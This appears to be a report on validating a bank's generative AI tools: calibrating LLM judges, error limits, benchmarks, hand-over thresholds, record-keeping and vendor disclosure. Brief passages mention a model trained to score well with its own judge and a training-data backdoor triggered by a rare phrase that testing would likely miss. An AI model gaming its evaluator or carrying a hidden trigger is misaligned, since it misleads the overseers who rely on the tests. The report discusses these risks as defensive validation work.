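Simple agreement can be misleading. If 95% of the assistant's replies are correct, a judge that passes everything will agree with people 95% of the time and catch no errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement. For the judge that passes everything, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.95, so κ is 0.

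*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) repeats a rule of thumb not to trust a judge until its grades agree with people's at a κ of at least 0.6 on at least 100 replies. For the assistant, 100 random replies might include only five wrong ones, so the bank should add more replies it knows to be wrong. Luo and Gao prefer to measure a judge by the share of bad cases it catches minus the share of good cases it wrongly flags, because the result doesn't depend on how common errors are.

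Studies of judges have had very mixed results. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions about policies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Agreement between GPT-5.4 and human graders reached a κ of 0.40 on groundedness and only 0.14 on correctness, both too low by the rule of thumb. GPT-5.4 was more lenient about correctness, giving an average score of 1.44 out of 2, compared with 1.24 from the human graders. It had received the retrieved passages, which show whether an answer is grounded but not always whether it is correct.

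The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, was too strict. It agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, which works out at a κ of about 0.74. It passed only 3% of the answers that people considered wrong but rejected 15% of those they considered correct, sometimes because the answer was vague. When testing for critical errors, a bank should prefer a strict judge, because staff can recheck the answers it rejects but may never look at a wrong answer it passes.

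Language-model judges seem to do best when the answer is short and definite. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) compared a judge with fixed rules on answers such as numbers and dates. Overall accuracy was 47.3% according to the judge and 46.8% according to the rules. If simple rules do nearly as well, a bank may not need a judge to check answers about fees and deadlines. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that a language model's grades for a demanding Polish legal exam differed substantially from those of the human examiners.

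Human reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people who checked whether sources supported 49 claims agreed on 87.8% of them. LLM judges agreed with one of those people on 80% to 90% of a larger sample, depending on the judge. A bank that required 99% agreement from its LLM judge might be setting a standard that its own staff could not meet.

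The evidence supports using judges for routine grading after calibrating them on the bank's own questions, with separate results for each measure and language. People should still grade the critical cases. Luo and Gao report that human reviewers and judges working together did best in both settings they compared, but their study was observational, so it can't show that the combination caused the improvement.

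### When the judge and the assistant are related

Supervisors want validators to be independent of developers. A bank could put the two in separate teams and still evaluate its assistant with a judge model from the same vendor as the assistant's model. The judge might then favour the assistant's style or make the same mistakes.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) looked for favouritism in 9,312 judgments by four families of older open-weight models. Each judge chose the better of two answers, and no model judged its own answers. Answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from the other judges. The order of the answers mattered even more, since swapping them changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The bank can avoid the order effect by having the judge grade each answer separately.

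Not every model used as a judge favours its own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to do so but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test that used recent models as judges, found no strong pattern of favouritism.

Shared mistakes are harder to detect because the judge and the assistant agree. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues studied shared mistakes in 18 models from six families in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026). If two models each miss 5% of easy questions independently, they should both miss the same question about 2.5 times in 1,000. If they both miss the same question 20 times in 1,000, they probably share a weakness. The researchers counted these excess shared mistakes, allowing for each question's difficulty, and then had three of the models judge answers to a different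 set of questions. Judges were more likely to approve wrong answers from models whose mistakes they shared. The rank correlation was about 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Models from different companies, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made some of the same mistakes. Choosing a judge from another vendor is still sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independence. The study used exam questions, so the problem could be larger or smaller with bank customers' questions.

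If 500 of 10,000 replies are wrong and the judge normally misses 10% of errors, it would pass 50 wrong replies. But if 200 of those errors come from a mistake the judge also makes, such as counting the deadline from the purchase, it would pass all 200 plus 10% of the other 300, or 230 in total. The bank would then think its assistant was much safer than it is.

Adding more judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Kuai and colleagues combined three judges and raised accuracy from 84.7% with a simple majority vote to 88.2% by giving less weight to judges that shared mistakes. Weighting the judges only by their past accuracy achieved 88.1%, so nearly all of the gain came from giving more weight to the better judges. For the assistant, an answer key that people have checked is probably a better safeguard than a third judge, because it gives the judge the right deadline, so the judge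 doesn't have to work it out from the card agreement.

Independence can also disappear during development. If the developers used a judge to improve the assistant, they may have trained the assistant to score well with that judge. Payzun and colleagues recommend changing judges and adding human spot checks. The validators should at least write their own criteria and use their own questions.

### What public benchmarks add

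A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The banking part of *τ-Knowledge* is one of the closest to the assistant's work. In it, a system helps simulated customers with requests such as replacing cards and disputing payments. Shi and colleagues wrote 97 tasks and 698 documents on an invented bank's products and rules. The system has to find the relevant rules and change the bank's records correctly. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that fixed checks of the final records decide the result of all but one task, which avoids the problems of LLM judges.

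When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best system completed 25.5% of tasks on a single try. No system completed more than 13.4% of tasks in all four of four tries. Even when systems were given the necessary documents, the best score was 39.7%, so better search would have solved only part of the problem. A common fault was guessing what a vague request meant. When asked which account had the best referral bonus, many systems assumed the customer meant credit cards.

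Scores have roughly doubled since then. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* put Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These scores don't indicate how often the card-services assistant would be wrong, because the benchmark tasks need an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 actions each, while the assistant mostly looks up a fee or a deadline and can't change any records.

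The scores are more relevant to a version that refunds fees by itself. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models on 50 tasks that bank staff might do, with eight attempts at each. The models fully completed between 34% and 55% of attempts. In one task, they had to credit a customer for returned goods and charge the processing fees. They charged the fees twice in 27 of 32 attempts, usually leaving the customer $344.20 short. Grok 4.7 completed 22 of the 25 conversational tasks at least once but did not complete any of them all eight times, so a successful demonstration is weak evidence that a system will work every day.

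Benchmarks can help a bank choose a model, and a very low score is a good reason to consider a different one. But a high score can't replace validation, because the benchmark doesn't test the model with the bank's own fee schedules, instructions or customers.

### Approve, restrict or refuse

Payzun and colleagues want validation to end in approval, conditional approval or rejection, with evidence for the decision. They also ask for separate results for each category. The validators of the card-services assistant might reach these decisions:

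| Area | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Card fees | 294 of 300 answers correct, with small errors in the rest | Launch |
| Dispute deadlines in English | 98 of 100 correct | Launch, with software inserting an approved sentence in place of the model's own wording |
| Dispute deadlines in Spanish | 92 of 100 correct | Send these customers to staff until the assistant passes a new test |
| Reports of stolen cards | 97 of 100 reach staff | Fix and retest before any launch |
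| Requests for other customers' data | No disclosure in 200 attempts | Launch, with an automatic check of every reply |

The bank can restrict most of these areas separately, but not stolen cards, because a customer may report one during any conversation. The whole launch therefore has to wait until the stolen-card problem is fixed, despite the 97% result. The retest needs new questions because the developers have seen the ones the model failed.

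Rejecting a model outright makes sense when the bank can't avoid a fault by restricting how the model is used. If the assistant invented refund promises in 5% of conversations, across all sorts of topics, any restriction that made it safe would also stop it from serving its purpose. The head of card services may press for a launch anyway, so the validators need enough authority to refuse.

### The credit-memo tool and its reviewer

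Validators test the credit-memo tool on past loan applications whose figures they have already checked. Software can compare each number in a draft with the tax return, and people can look for important facts that the draft leaves out. A memo that doesn't mention falling sales may mislead the person who approves the loan, even if every sentence in it is true.

The calculations need checking too. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, all 32 attempts failed to work out how much a business could still pay its suppliers. In one attempt that Rupawalla traced, the model read how much of the loan the business had already drawn but left that amount out of the calculation. The credit-memo tool could copy the $180,000 in available cash correctly and still get the repayment ratio wrong.

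A loan officer reviews every draft, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues list expert review among the controls on generative AI. But officers may come to trust the tool too much, so validators have to test the officer and the tool together. In the earlier example with planted errors, the tool made a serious mistake in 4% of drafts and officers caught 70% of those mistakes, which left serious mistakes in 1.2% of signed memos. If officers make serious mistakes in only 1% of the memos they write themselves, the tool has made the memos slightly worse, even with the review. Officers would have to catch at least 75% of the tool's mistakes to match their own work.

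The validators can measure this before launch by giving the same applications to two groups of officers, one with the tool and one without. They should plant some errors that make the borrower look stronger and some that make it look weaker, and count how many of each kind the officers miss. If officers miss too many, the bank could have them calculate the repayment ratio from the tax return before they see the draft.

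A better tool won't necessarily lead to better memos. Suppose an update halves the tool's serious mistakes to 2% of drafts, but officers relax and catch only 40% of them. Mistakes would remain in 1.2% of signed memos, the same as before.

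## How does a bank decide how many errors are acceptable?

Supervisors generally expect a bank to limit a model's errors but let the bank choose the limits. The 2011 US guidance, in the FDIC's version (2024), called for "targets for model accuracy" and for changes to models whose results consistently fell outside "predetermined thresholds of acceptability". The April 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC mentions only a bank's own "established performance thresholds" and does not cover generative AI. Under the OCC's November framework, according to Morrison Foerster, a bank may set thresholds to suit a use case's consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change.

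Other countries take the same approach. In a 2022 draft of the British principles, *Model risk management principle for banks*, the Prudential Regulation Authority asked firms for guidelines on setting "a maximum tolerance" for models that perform worse than expected. Canadian institutions also set their own breach thresholds and escalation procedures, according to Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025). In Singapore, most of the banks the MAS reviewed in 2024 had documented thresholds agreed by developers and validators, according to Clifford Chance's *Good practices for AI model risk management* (2025). The MAS then proposed that every institution add AI thresholds and an AI risk appetite to its existing framework, as Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) reports.

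This freedom makes sense because the same error rate can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. But the bank then has to derive a number and be able to defend it to an examiner.

### From harm to a limit

The imaginary bank has sorted the card-services assistant's possible errors into critical, serious and minor, so it can now estimate what each kind costs customers. Suppose one in ten customers who receive a critical error, such as a wrong dispute deadline, loses a $900 claim. The average harm is $90 per critical error. Garcia-Lorite and Merino define expected loss as Σpᵢcᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of an outcome and cᵢ is its cost. Multiplying the expected loss per conversation by 200,000 conversations gives the monthly harm. The last column of the table shows how many tests the bank would need to run without a critical error to support each limit, as the next part explains.

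| Critical error rate | Errors a month | Lost claims a month | Customers' losses a month | Error-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 200 | $180,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 20 | $18,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 2 | $1,800 | 30,000 |

The bank might choose 0.1%. With a higher limit, it would struggle to find and compensate 2,000 misled customers a month. With a lower one, staff would need 1,000 hours to grade 30,000 replies at two minutes each. The second reason concerns how much the bank can check, not how many errors customers should have to accept, and the bank should admit this in its records. It also shouldn't weigh customers' losses against its own savings on call-centre staff, because customers don't share in those savings.

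The bank might accept a 1% rate of serious errors, which cause an average of $10 of harm each, or $20,000 a month. It might accept a 5% rate of minor errors, at 50 cents each, or $5,000 a month. It needs all three limits because, with only a limit on the total, the developers could allow more lost claims and stay under it by removing some awkward sentences.

A bank should not accept even one error of some kinds. For example, if a tester sees the assistant reveal another customer's payments, the bank should stop the launch and find the cause. This rule covers what to do after finding an error, and no number of tests can show that the true rate is zero. Staying within a limit also doesn't make an error lawful, so the bank still has to put right the cases it finds.

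### How much can a clean test prove?

If validators run n independent tests and the true rate of critical errors is p, the chance that they find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. When they find none, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 300 tests without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%, or 2,000 of the assistant's 200,000 conversations a month. After 3,000, it is about 0.1%, or 200 conversations. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't rule out one just below the bound. The same rule makes some of the earlier test results less reassuring. Even if all 100 simulated customers in the stolen-card retest reach an employee, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 3%, or 60 of the 2,000 stolen-card reports a month.

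If the validators find two errors in 1,000 tests, the observed error rate is 0.2%, but the upper bound is about 0.63%, or 1,260 conversations a month. To support a limit of 0.1%, they would need about 4,750 tests if they found one error and about 6,300 if they found two. They should fix the number of tests and permitted errors before testing starts. If they keep adding tests until the assistant passes, an assistant that exceeds the limit will have more than a 5% chance of passing.

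A strict test also rejects good systems. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without an error. Allowing up to two errors in 6,300 tests raises its chance of passing to 39%. The developers therefore need to build a system with an error rate far below the limit, or the bank needs to pay for a larger test.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Asking 600 questions five times each produces 3,000 replies, but if the assistant always gets a given question either right or wrong, the repeats add no information. The bound is then 3/600, or 0.5%. More generally, if each question is asked m times, n total replies are worth about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tests, where ρ is the correlation between repeats. With five repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 replies are worth 1,000 tests. Garcia-Lorite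 and Merino add that nobody can verify independence, even between separate runs, when a closed model is available only through a vendor's interface.

The tests must also resemble real conversations. Suppose deadline questions and reports of unauthorised payments make up 12,000 of the 200,000 conversations. If critical errors could happen only there, the validators could test just those topics, and 180 clean tests would give a bound of 1.7%, or about 200 errors a month. That is far less work than running 3,000 tests, but the validators would miss errors in other topics, such as the assistant revealing someone's payments during a chat about fees.

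In the example, a limit of 0.1% could still let one in 60 customers with an urgent problem receive a critical error, so the bank should add a separate limit for these topics. A limit of 0.5% would allow 60 critical errors a month and require about 600 tests with no critical errors. Neither limit would do much to prevent deliberate misuse, because attackers look for wording that works and then repeat it.

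### Comparison with human staff

Call-centre employees also make mistakes, so the bank needs to know how often. It could send them the same 1,000 questions through the usual chat channel, mixed with real ones. Graders would apply the same answer key to the employees' and the AI's replies without knowing who wrote them. The comparison would be unfair if employees got easier questions, or had more time than usual and the card agreement to consult.

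Suppose the employees make six critical errors and the assistant makes two. This is only weak evidence that the assistant is better, because the numbers are small. If the two were equally good and never made errors on the same question, the eight errors would split at least this favourably for the assistant about 14% of the time, the same as the chance of getting two heads or fewer in eight coin tosses. The assistant's upper bound of 0.63% is also slightly above the employees' observed rate of 0.6%.

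If a larger test confirms the difference, a limit of 0.1% could do harm, because rejecting an assistant with a rate of 0.2% would leave customers with staff who make three times as many critical errors. But an employee's misunderstanding affects only that employee's customers, while the assistant may repeat its mistake to everyone who asks in the same way. That is a good reason to set a stricter limit for the assistant than for staff, though probably not one six times stricter. The bank might approve a temporary exception for topics on which the assistant clearly does better than staff. In their 2022 draft, British supervisors wanted exceptions for model use to be temporary and to have senior managers' support.

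In the earlier credit-memo example, 1.2% of memos prepared with the tool had serious mistakes, compared with 1% of those prepared without it. The bank would need more than 30,000 memos in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference. It can't detect the difference by counting natural mistakes, which is another reason to plant errors.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

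A language model can grade thousands of test replies, but its own mistakes distort the result. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct replies that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from these two definitions. The judge flags some replies correctly and others by mistake, so:

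observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 5% of replies as wrong, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The true error rate is then (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or about 2.3%. Among 10,000 replies, about 230 are wrong, and the judge flags 207 of them. It also flags 293 of the 9,770 correct replies, so most of its 500 flags are false alarms.

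The answer depends heavily on the specificity, as the table shows for the same observed rate of 5%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 2.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 3.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0% |

A one-point fall in the judge's specificity halves the corrected error rate, while a ten-point fall in its sensitivity barely changes it. This is because correct replies greatly outnumber wrong ones, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags. If the validators estimated specificity from only 100 correct replies and the judge passed 97 of them, the 95% confidence interval for specificity would run from about 0.915 to 0.994, and the corrected error rate could be anywhere from zero to 4.9%. With 2,000 correct replies, that range would narrow to roughly 1.5% to 3.1%, before counting the uncertainty in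 the other two inputs.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include this uncertainty in the result. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it had a sensitivity of 0.871 (61 of 70) and a specificity of 0.968 (91 of 94). The researchers then drew new random samples of papers and new values for the judge's accuracy 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results. They sampled whole papers because pairs from the same paper are related. Repeats of the same question are also related, so the bank's validators could sample whole questions, each with all its repeats.

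According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, meaning that its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small. If the denominator is 0.15, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by nearly seven points.

A "positive" is a correct answer in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) but a failure in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), so sensitivity in one paper is specificity in the other. Swapping 0.90 and 0.97 in the bank's example gives an error rate of −5.7%. A negative rate is impossible, so the mistake is easy to spot here, but a swap won't always produce an impossible result.

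The validators can avoid the fraction by starting from the human grades. Suppose people grade 500 replies and find 2.4% wrong, while the judge flags 5.4% of the same replies and 5% of the full set. The judge's flag rate is 0.4 points lower on the full set, so the validators subtract 0.4 points from the human figure, which gives 2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a version of this method that applies only part of the adjustment when that makes the estimate more precise. The replies that people grade must come from the assistant under test. The validators might reuse measurements of the judge's sensitivity and specificity for another assistant, but only if the judge makes the same mistakes on that assistant's replies, and a vendor's update could also break that assumption.

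Neither method can support a limit of 0.1%, because the judge's false alarms far outnumber such rare errors. This judge would flag 3% of replies if there were no critical errors, and 3.09% if the error rate were at the limit. The bank should instead have people recheck every flagged reply. In 3,000 tests, they would recheck about 90 replies, which would take about three hours. If none contains a critical error, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/(3,000 × 0.90), or 0.11%, where the 0.90 accounts for the tenth of critical errors that the judge misses. The validators would need about 3,330 tests to lower that bound to 0.1%.

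### When should the assistant hand over to a person?

A launch limit applies to the whole system. The bank can also set a confidence threshold for individual conversations, so that the assistant hands over to an employee whenever an answer scores below it. Raising the threshold lets fewer wrong answers through but creates more work for staff.

The score might come from the probabilities of the words in the reply, from asking the model how sure it is, or from how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Each method has a weakness. Word probabilities reflect the choice of wording as well as the facts, so a model may split its probability between "60 days" and "sixty days". A model's statement that it is 95% sure is also generated text, so it may be wrong too.

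Agreement between repeated answers can also mislead. Garcia-Lorite and Merino's experiment on the best album ever wasn't designed to test confidence, but it illustrates the problem. When the user claimed to be female, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in all 50 runs at the lowest temperature, but perfect agreement on a matter of taste is not evidence of correctness. The model's preference also depended on the format: *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* led the combined ranking when the model could list several albums, yet the model never chose it when it had to name just one. A bank that uses agreement as a score should therefore test it with customers' real wording.

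A score is calibrated if it matches the share of correct answers, so answers scored 0.90 are right 90% of the time. Validators can check this by grouping graded answers by score. The results below are invented and scaled to a month's conversations.

| Confidence score | Conversations | Average score | Actually correct | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 150,000 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 900 |
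| 0.95 to 0.99 | 30,000 | 97% | 96% | 1,200 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 14,000 | 93% | 90% | 1,400 |
| Below 0.90 | 6,000 | 80% | 75% | 1,500 |

The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of conversations in each group. Here it is only 0.6 percentage points, but the gap is five points in the lowest group, where the bank most needs a reliable score. The validators should look at the groups separately and base the threshold on measured accuracy, not on the scores.

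Suppose a handed-over conversation takes an employee six minutes, and employees give a wrong answer, of any severity, in 2% of conversations.

| Hand over below | Conversations for staff | Staff hours | Wrong answers by the assistant | Wrong answers by staff | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 0.90 | 6,000 | 600 | 3,500 | 120 | 3,620 |
| 0.95 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,100 | 400 | 2,500 |
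| 0.99 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 |

The first 600 staff hours prevent 1,380 wrong answers, or 2.3 an hour. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 takes another 3,000 hours and prevents only 600 more, or one every five hours. Handing everything to staff would increase errors, because staff are wrong in 2% of cases and the assistant is wrong in only 0.6% of its most confident answers.

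The best threshold also depends on the topic. If six minutes of an employee's time costs $4, handing a question to an employee is worthwhile when the difference between the assistant's and the employee's chances of error, multiplied by the harm from an error, exceeds $4. For a deadline question with an average harm of $90, handing over is worthwhile once the assistant's chance of error passes about 6.4%. For a fee question with a harm of $10, it isn't worthwhile even at 25%. Reports of stolen cards should go to staff whatever the score, since the assistant might mistake one for a fee question and still give its answer a high confidence score.

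### Who approves the limit, and is it too precise?

The people who want to launch the assistant shouldn't decide alone how good it has to be. The head of card services could propose the limits, the validators could challenge them, and a risk committee could approve them. OSFI describes a model approver as a person or committee authorized to approve a model's use, typically after considering the reviewer's findings. Under the Canadian guideline, a model's risk rating determines how senior the approver must be, according to Blakes' *OSFI releases final Guideline E-23 for model risk management and AI use*.

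Before the validators report their results, the committee should record its members' names, the date, the estimates of harm and any disagreement. Otherwise it may set the limit to fit the results, for example by accepting an error rate of 0.7% after learning that the upper bound is 0.63%.

This arithmetic can make guesses look more precise than they are. Nobody knows that exactly one in ten misled customers loses a claim, and privacy has no obvious price. A committee may also treat 0.09% as safe and 0.11% as dangerous, although no realistic test could tell them apart. The 2011 guidance recommended using ranges to avoid "spurious precision".

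The objection justifies showing the uncertainty, but the bank still needs a number. A bank that launches the assistant without a limit accepts whatever error rate the assistant turns out to have, which nobody has approved and validators can't challenge. If the limit is written down, validators can question the assumptions behind it. If anywhere from one in 20 to one in five misled customers loses a claim, an error rate of 0.1% costs customers $9,000 to $36,000 a month and a rate of 1% costs them $90,000 to $360,000. The estimate is rough, but the bank would reject 1% at either end of the range.

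Making every assumption as cautious as possible doesn't solve the problem either. The 2011 guidance warned that a choice which appears conservative may not be. For example, raising the hand-over threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 looks safer but sends 30,000 more conversations a month to staff. If the bank hasn't hired enough people to answer them, a customer reporting a stolen card will wait behind customers asking about late fees.

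## What must a bank document, and what can it learn about a vendor's model?

The people who have to defend the card-services assistant in two years may not be the ones who approved it, so a bank needs a file from which a competent outsider can learn what the system is for, how the bank tested it and why it approved it. No US text strictly requires such a file for a chatbot. The April guidance leaves out generative AI, and in November the OCC wrote only about what a bank "may" document.

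The reasons for a decision are the easiest part of the file to leave out. A test report might show that eight of 100 Spanish answers about deadlines were wrong, but not why the bank launched the assistant anyway. The bank can check the file by giving it to a validator from another team and asking, for example, "Why is this system medium risk?" The file is incomplete if the validator has to ask the developers.

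### One record for each use

A scorecard usually has one use, so a record of the model also describes that use. A language model can have dozens. If the imaginary bank uses its vendor's model for 40 tasks, including the card-services assistant and the credit-memo tool, a single record of the model couldn't give one purpose, owner or risk tier for all of them.

The bank therefore organises its records mainly by use case. It also keeps one record of the vendor's model, with the contract, the versions in use and the known weaknesses, and links that record to all 40 use cases. When the vendor announces a new version, the bank can look up which systems use the old one and test the riskiest first. For a general office assistant such as Copilot, the bank could write one entry for each permitted group of tasks, such as summarising internal documents.

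The invented entry below describes the card-services assistant after the developers have fixed the faults that validators found.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers logged-in customers' questions about card fees and disputed payments |
| Banned uses | Loan advice, credit decisions, refunds, filing disputes, opening or changing accounts |
| Owner | Head of card services |
| Risk tier | Medium: it takes no actions, but nobody reads its answers before customers do |
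| Model | Vendor's version of 1 September 2026, at temperature 0; available until at least 1 September 2027 |
| Standing instructions | Version 17, approved 2 November 2026 |
| Document store | Fee schedules, card agreements and dispute procedures as of 2 November 2026 |
| Tools it may call | Document search and transfer to staff |
| Test results | No critical errors in 3,330 general tests or in 600 English tests on urgent topics; six minor errors in 300 fee answers |
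| Known limits | Eight of 100 Spanish answers on deadlines were wrong, so staff handle these questions; not tested with customers' AI agents |
| Thresholds | Critical errors: 0.1% overall, 0.5% on urgent topics; serious errors: 1%; minor errors: 5%; suspend after any disclosure of another customer's data |
| Fallback | Older chatbot with prewritten answers, and the phone line |
| Approval | Risk committee, 16 November 2026; one member wanted the high tier |
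| Next review | 17 May 2027, or before any change of model version or purpose |

The entry is short enough to read and keep up to date. The test questions, replies, grades and committee minutes belong in linked files. The dates and version numbers connect the test results to one particular system. If someone puts version 18 of the standing instructions into use without new tests, an examiner can see that the results no longer apply to the live assistant.

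FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* explains that banks should document their customisations of vendor models covered by the April guidance. The assistant's standing instructions and document store are customisations too, and they affect its answers at least as much as most settings on a bought scorecard affect the score.

### Reconstructing an answer

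Suppose a customer complains in June that the bank's AI assistant told her in March she had 90 days to dispute a charge. If the bank stored the reply, it can confirm what she read. To find out why the assistant produced that reply, the bank also needs a record of everything that went into it, including the retrieved passages and the model's settings, and of any changes other software made to the reply.

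If the retrieved passage came from the Toronto card agreement, which allows 90 days, the search caused the error. If the passage was the right one but the model's draft gave the wrong deadline, the model caused it. If the draft gave the correct deadline, the error came from the software that replaces the model's wording with an approved sentence. The bank can distinguish these cases only if it logs both the model's draft and the reply the customer saw. It should also store the retrieved passages, or keep every old version of its documents, because a link to "the current card agreement" will lead to June's text.

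Even with a complete log and a temperature of 0, the bank may not be able to reproduce the assistant's reply, because rounding can give slightly different results when the vendor's computers add the same numbers in a different order. For example, a computer that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it added from left to right, since it would round 100.4 down both times. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round that to 101. The order can change with the number of customers' requests that the vendor's computers process together.

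If these differences give each token in a 150-token reply a 0.1% chance of changing on a rerun, the whole reply will match the original only about 86% of the time. One early change can alter everything after it. The vendor may also have withdrawn the March version by June, in which case the bank can't rerun it with any settings.

A bank can investigate most complaints without reproducing the original reply exactly. If the March version is still available, the bank can run the logged input 100 times and group the replies by meaning. If 95 replies give the wrong deadline, almost everyone who asked in the same way was misled. If only three do, the error was rare, but 5,000 similar questions a month would still have produced about 150 wrong answers. The result helps the bank decide how widely to search for other customers to contact.

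### Keeping logs without keeping everything

Regulations E and Z generally require banks to keep evidence of compliance for two years. A conversation in which a customer reports an unauthorised payment may be part of that evidence, but a question about a late fee usually isn't. At 200,000 conversations a month, two years of logs would hold 4.8 million conversations, many of them about people's money troubles.

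The bank could keep the 12,000 monthly conversations about deadlines and unauthorised payments for two years and the rest for six months. It would then hold about 1.4 million conversations, 70% fewer than if it kept them all for two years. This plan depends on the bank sorting the conversations correctly. If the assistant mistakes a report of a stolen payment for a fee question, the bank may file the conversation under fees and delete it early. A separate check for words such as "stolen" or "never bought" would reduce this risk, and the bank should stop deleting a customer's conversations as soon as the customer complains.

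Removing account numbers from conversation logs protects customers but can destroy evidence. If the assistant showed one customer another's account number, a reviewer could not see the leak in a log with all the numbers blanked out. The bank can instead replace each account number with a unique code, so that a reviewer would see that two customers' codes appeared in one conversation without learning either number. Only the staff who investigate complaints would need access to the original numbers.

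The vendor may also keep copies of customers' conversations. Morrison Foerster lists vendor use and cross-border processing among the privacy matters in the OCC's November framework, which a bank may revisit when it changes its model or provider. If the bank deletes a conversation after six months but its vendor keeps it for three years, the deletion does little for the customer's privacy. The contract needs to state how long the vendor keeps messages and whether it may train models on them.

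### What a vendor will show

Vendors of leading language models typically publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and known risks. They usually do not disclose the training data or the weights, the numbers set during training.

| Evidence | Can a bank usually get it? | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Yes | Finding general weaknesses that the bank should test for |
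| Independent security audit | Yes, often in confidence | Judging how well the vendor protects data |
| Results on banking tasks | Sometimes | Choosing which models to test |
| Notice of new versions | Yes, if the contract provides for it | Planning new tests |
| Training data | No, beyond a general description | Finding errors and gaps in what the model learned |
| Weights | Only if the developer publishes them | Keeping a fixed version in use |

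Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America suggests asking vendors how they trained a model, what data it contains, where the data came from and how old they are (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*). The question about age may be the most practical, because a vendor can answer it without revealing its sources. Training data that end in early 2026 won't cover the July change to US fair-lending rules, for example.

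If a developer publishes a model's weights, the bank can run the model on its own computers and keep a tested version for as long as it likes. The bank would need the hardware and specialists, and it couldn't tell from the weights why the model misreads a deadline.

The bank can make up for much of what vendors keep secret by running its own tests. It can check whether the assistant quotes the right deadline without knowing which websites the model was trained on. Results on the bank's own unpublished questions may even be better evidence than a vendor's benchmark results, since the benchmark questions may have been in the model's training data.

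Tests can't entirely replace the missing information. Someone might have tampered with the training data so that the model behaves differently when a prompt contains a particular phrase. If the phrase appears in one conversation in a million, 3,330 tests have about a 0.3% chance of including it. The bank also can't learn from tests whether the vendor had the right to use its training data, or how the next version will behave.

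The Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, recommends compensating controls such as checking inputs and outputs, benchmarking, and releasing systems in stages. The assistant's approved sentence about deadlines is one such control. It limits the harm from an undiscovered fault, but only if the fault affects an answer the bank thought to protect.

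### The 2023 guidance on vendors

The most detailed US guidance on buying a chatbot covers third parties in general rather than models specifically. The OCC (2023), Federal Reserve and FDIC issued it jointly in June 2023, and it applies to "any business arrangement" between a bank and another organisation. That includes buying generative AI, even though the April 2026 guidance on models excludes the technology. It applies to every bank the Federal Reserve supervises, whatever its size, according to the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023). Like other guidance, it isn't binding.

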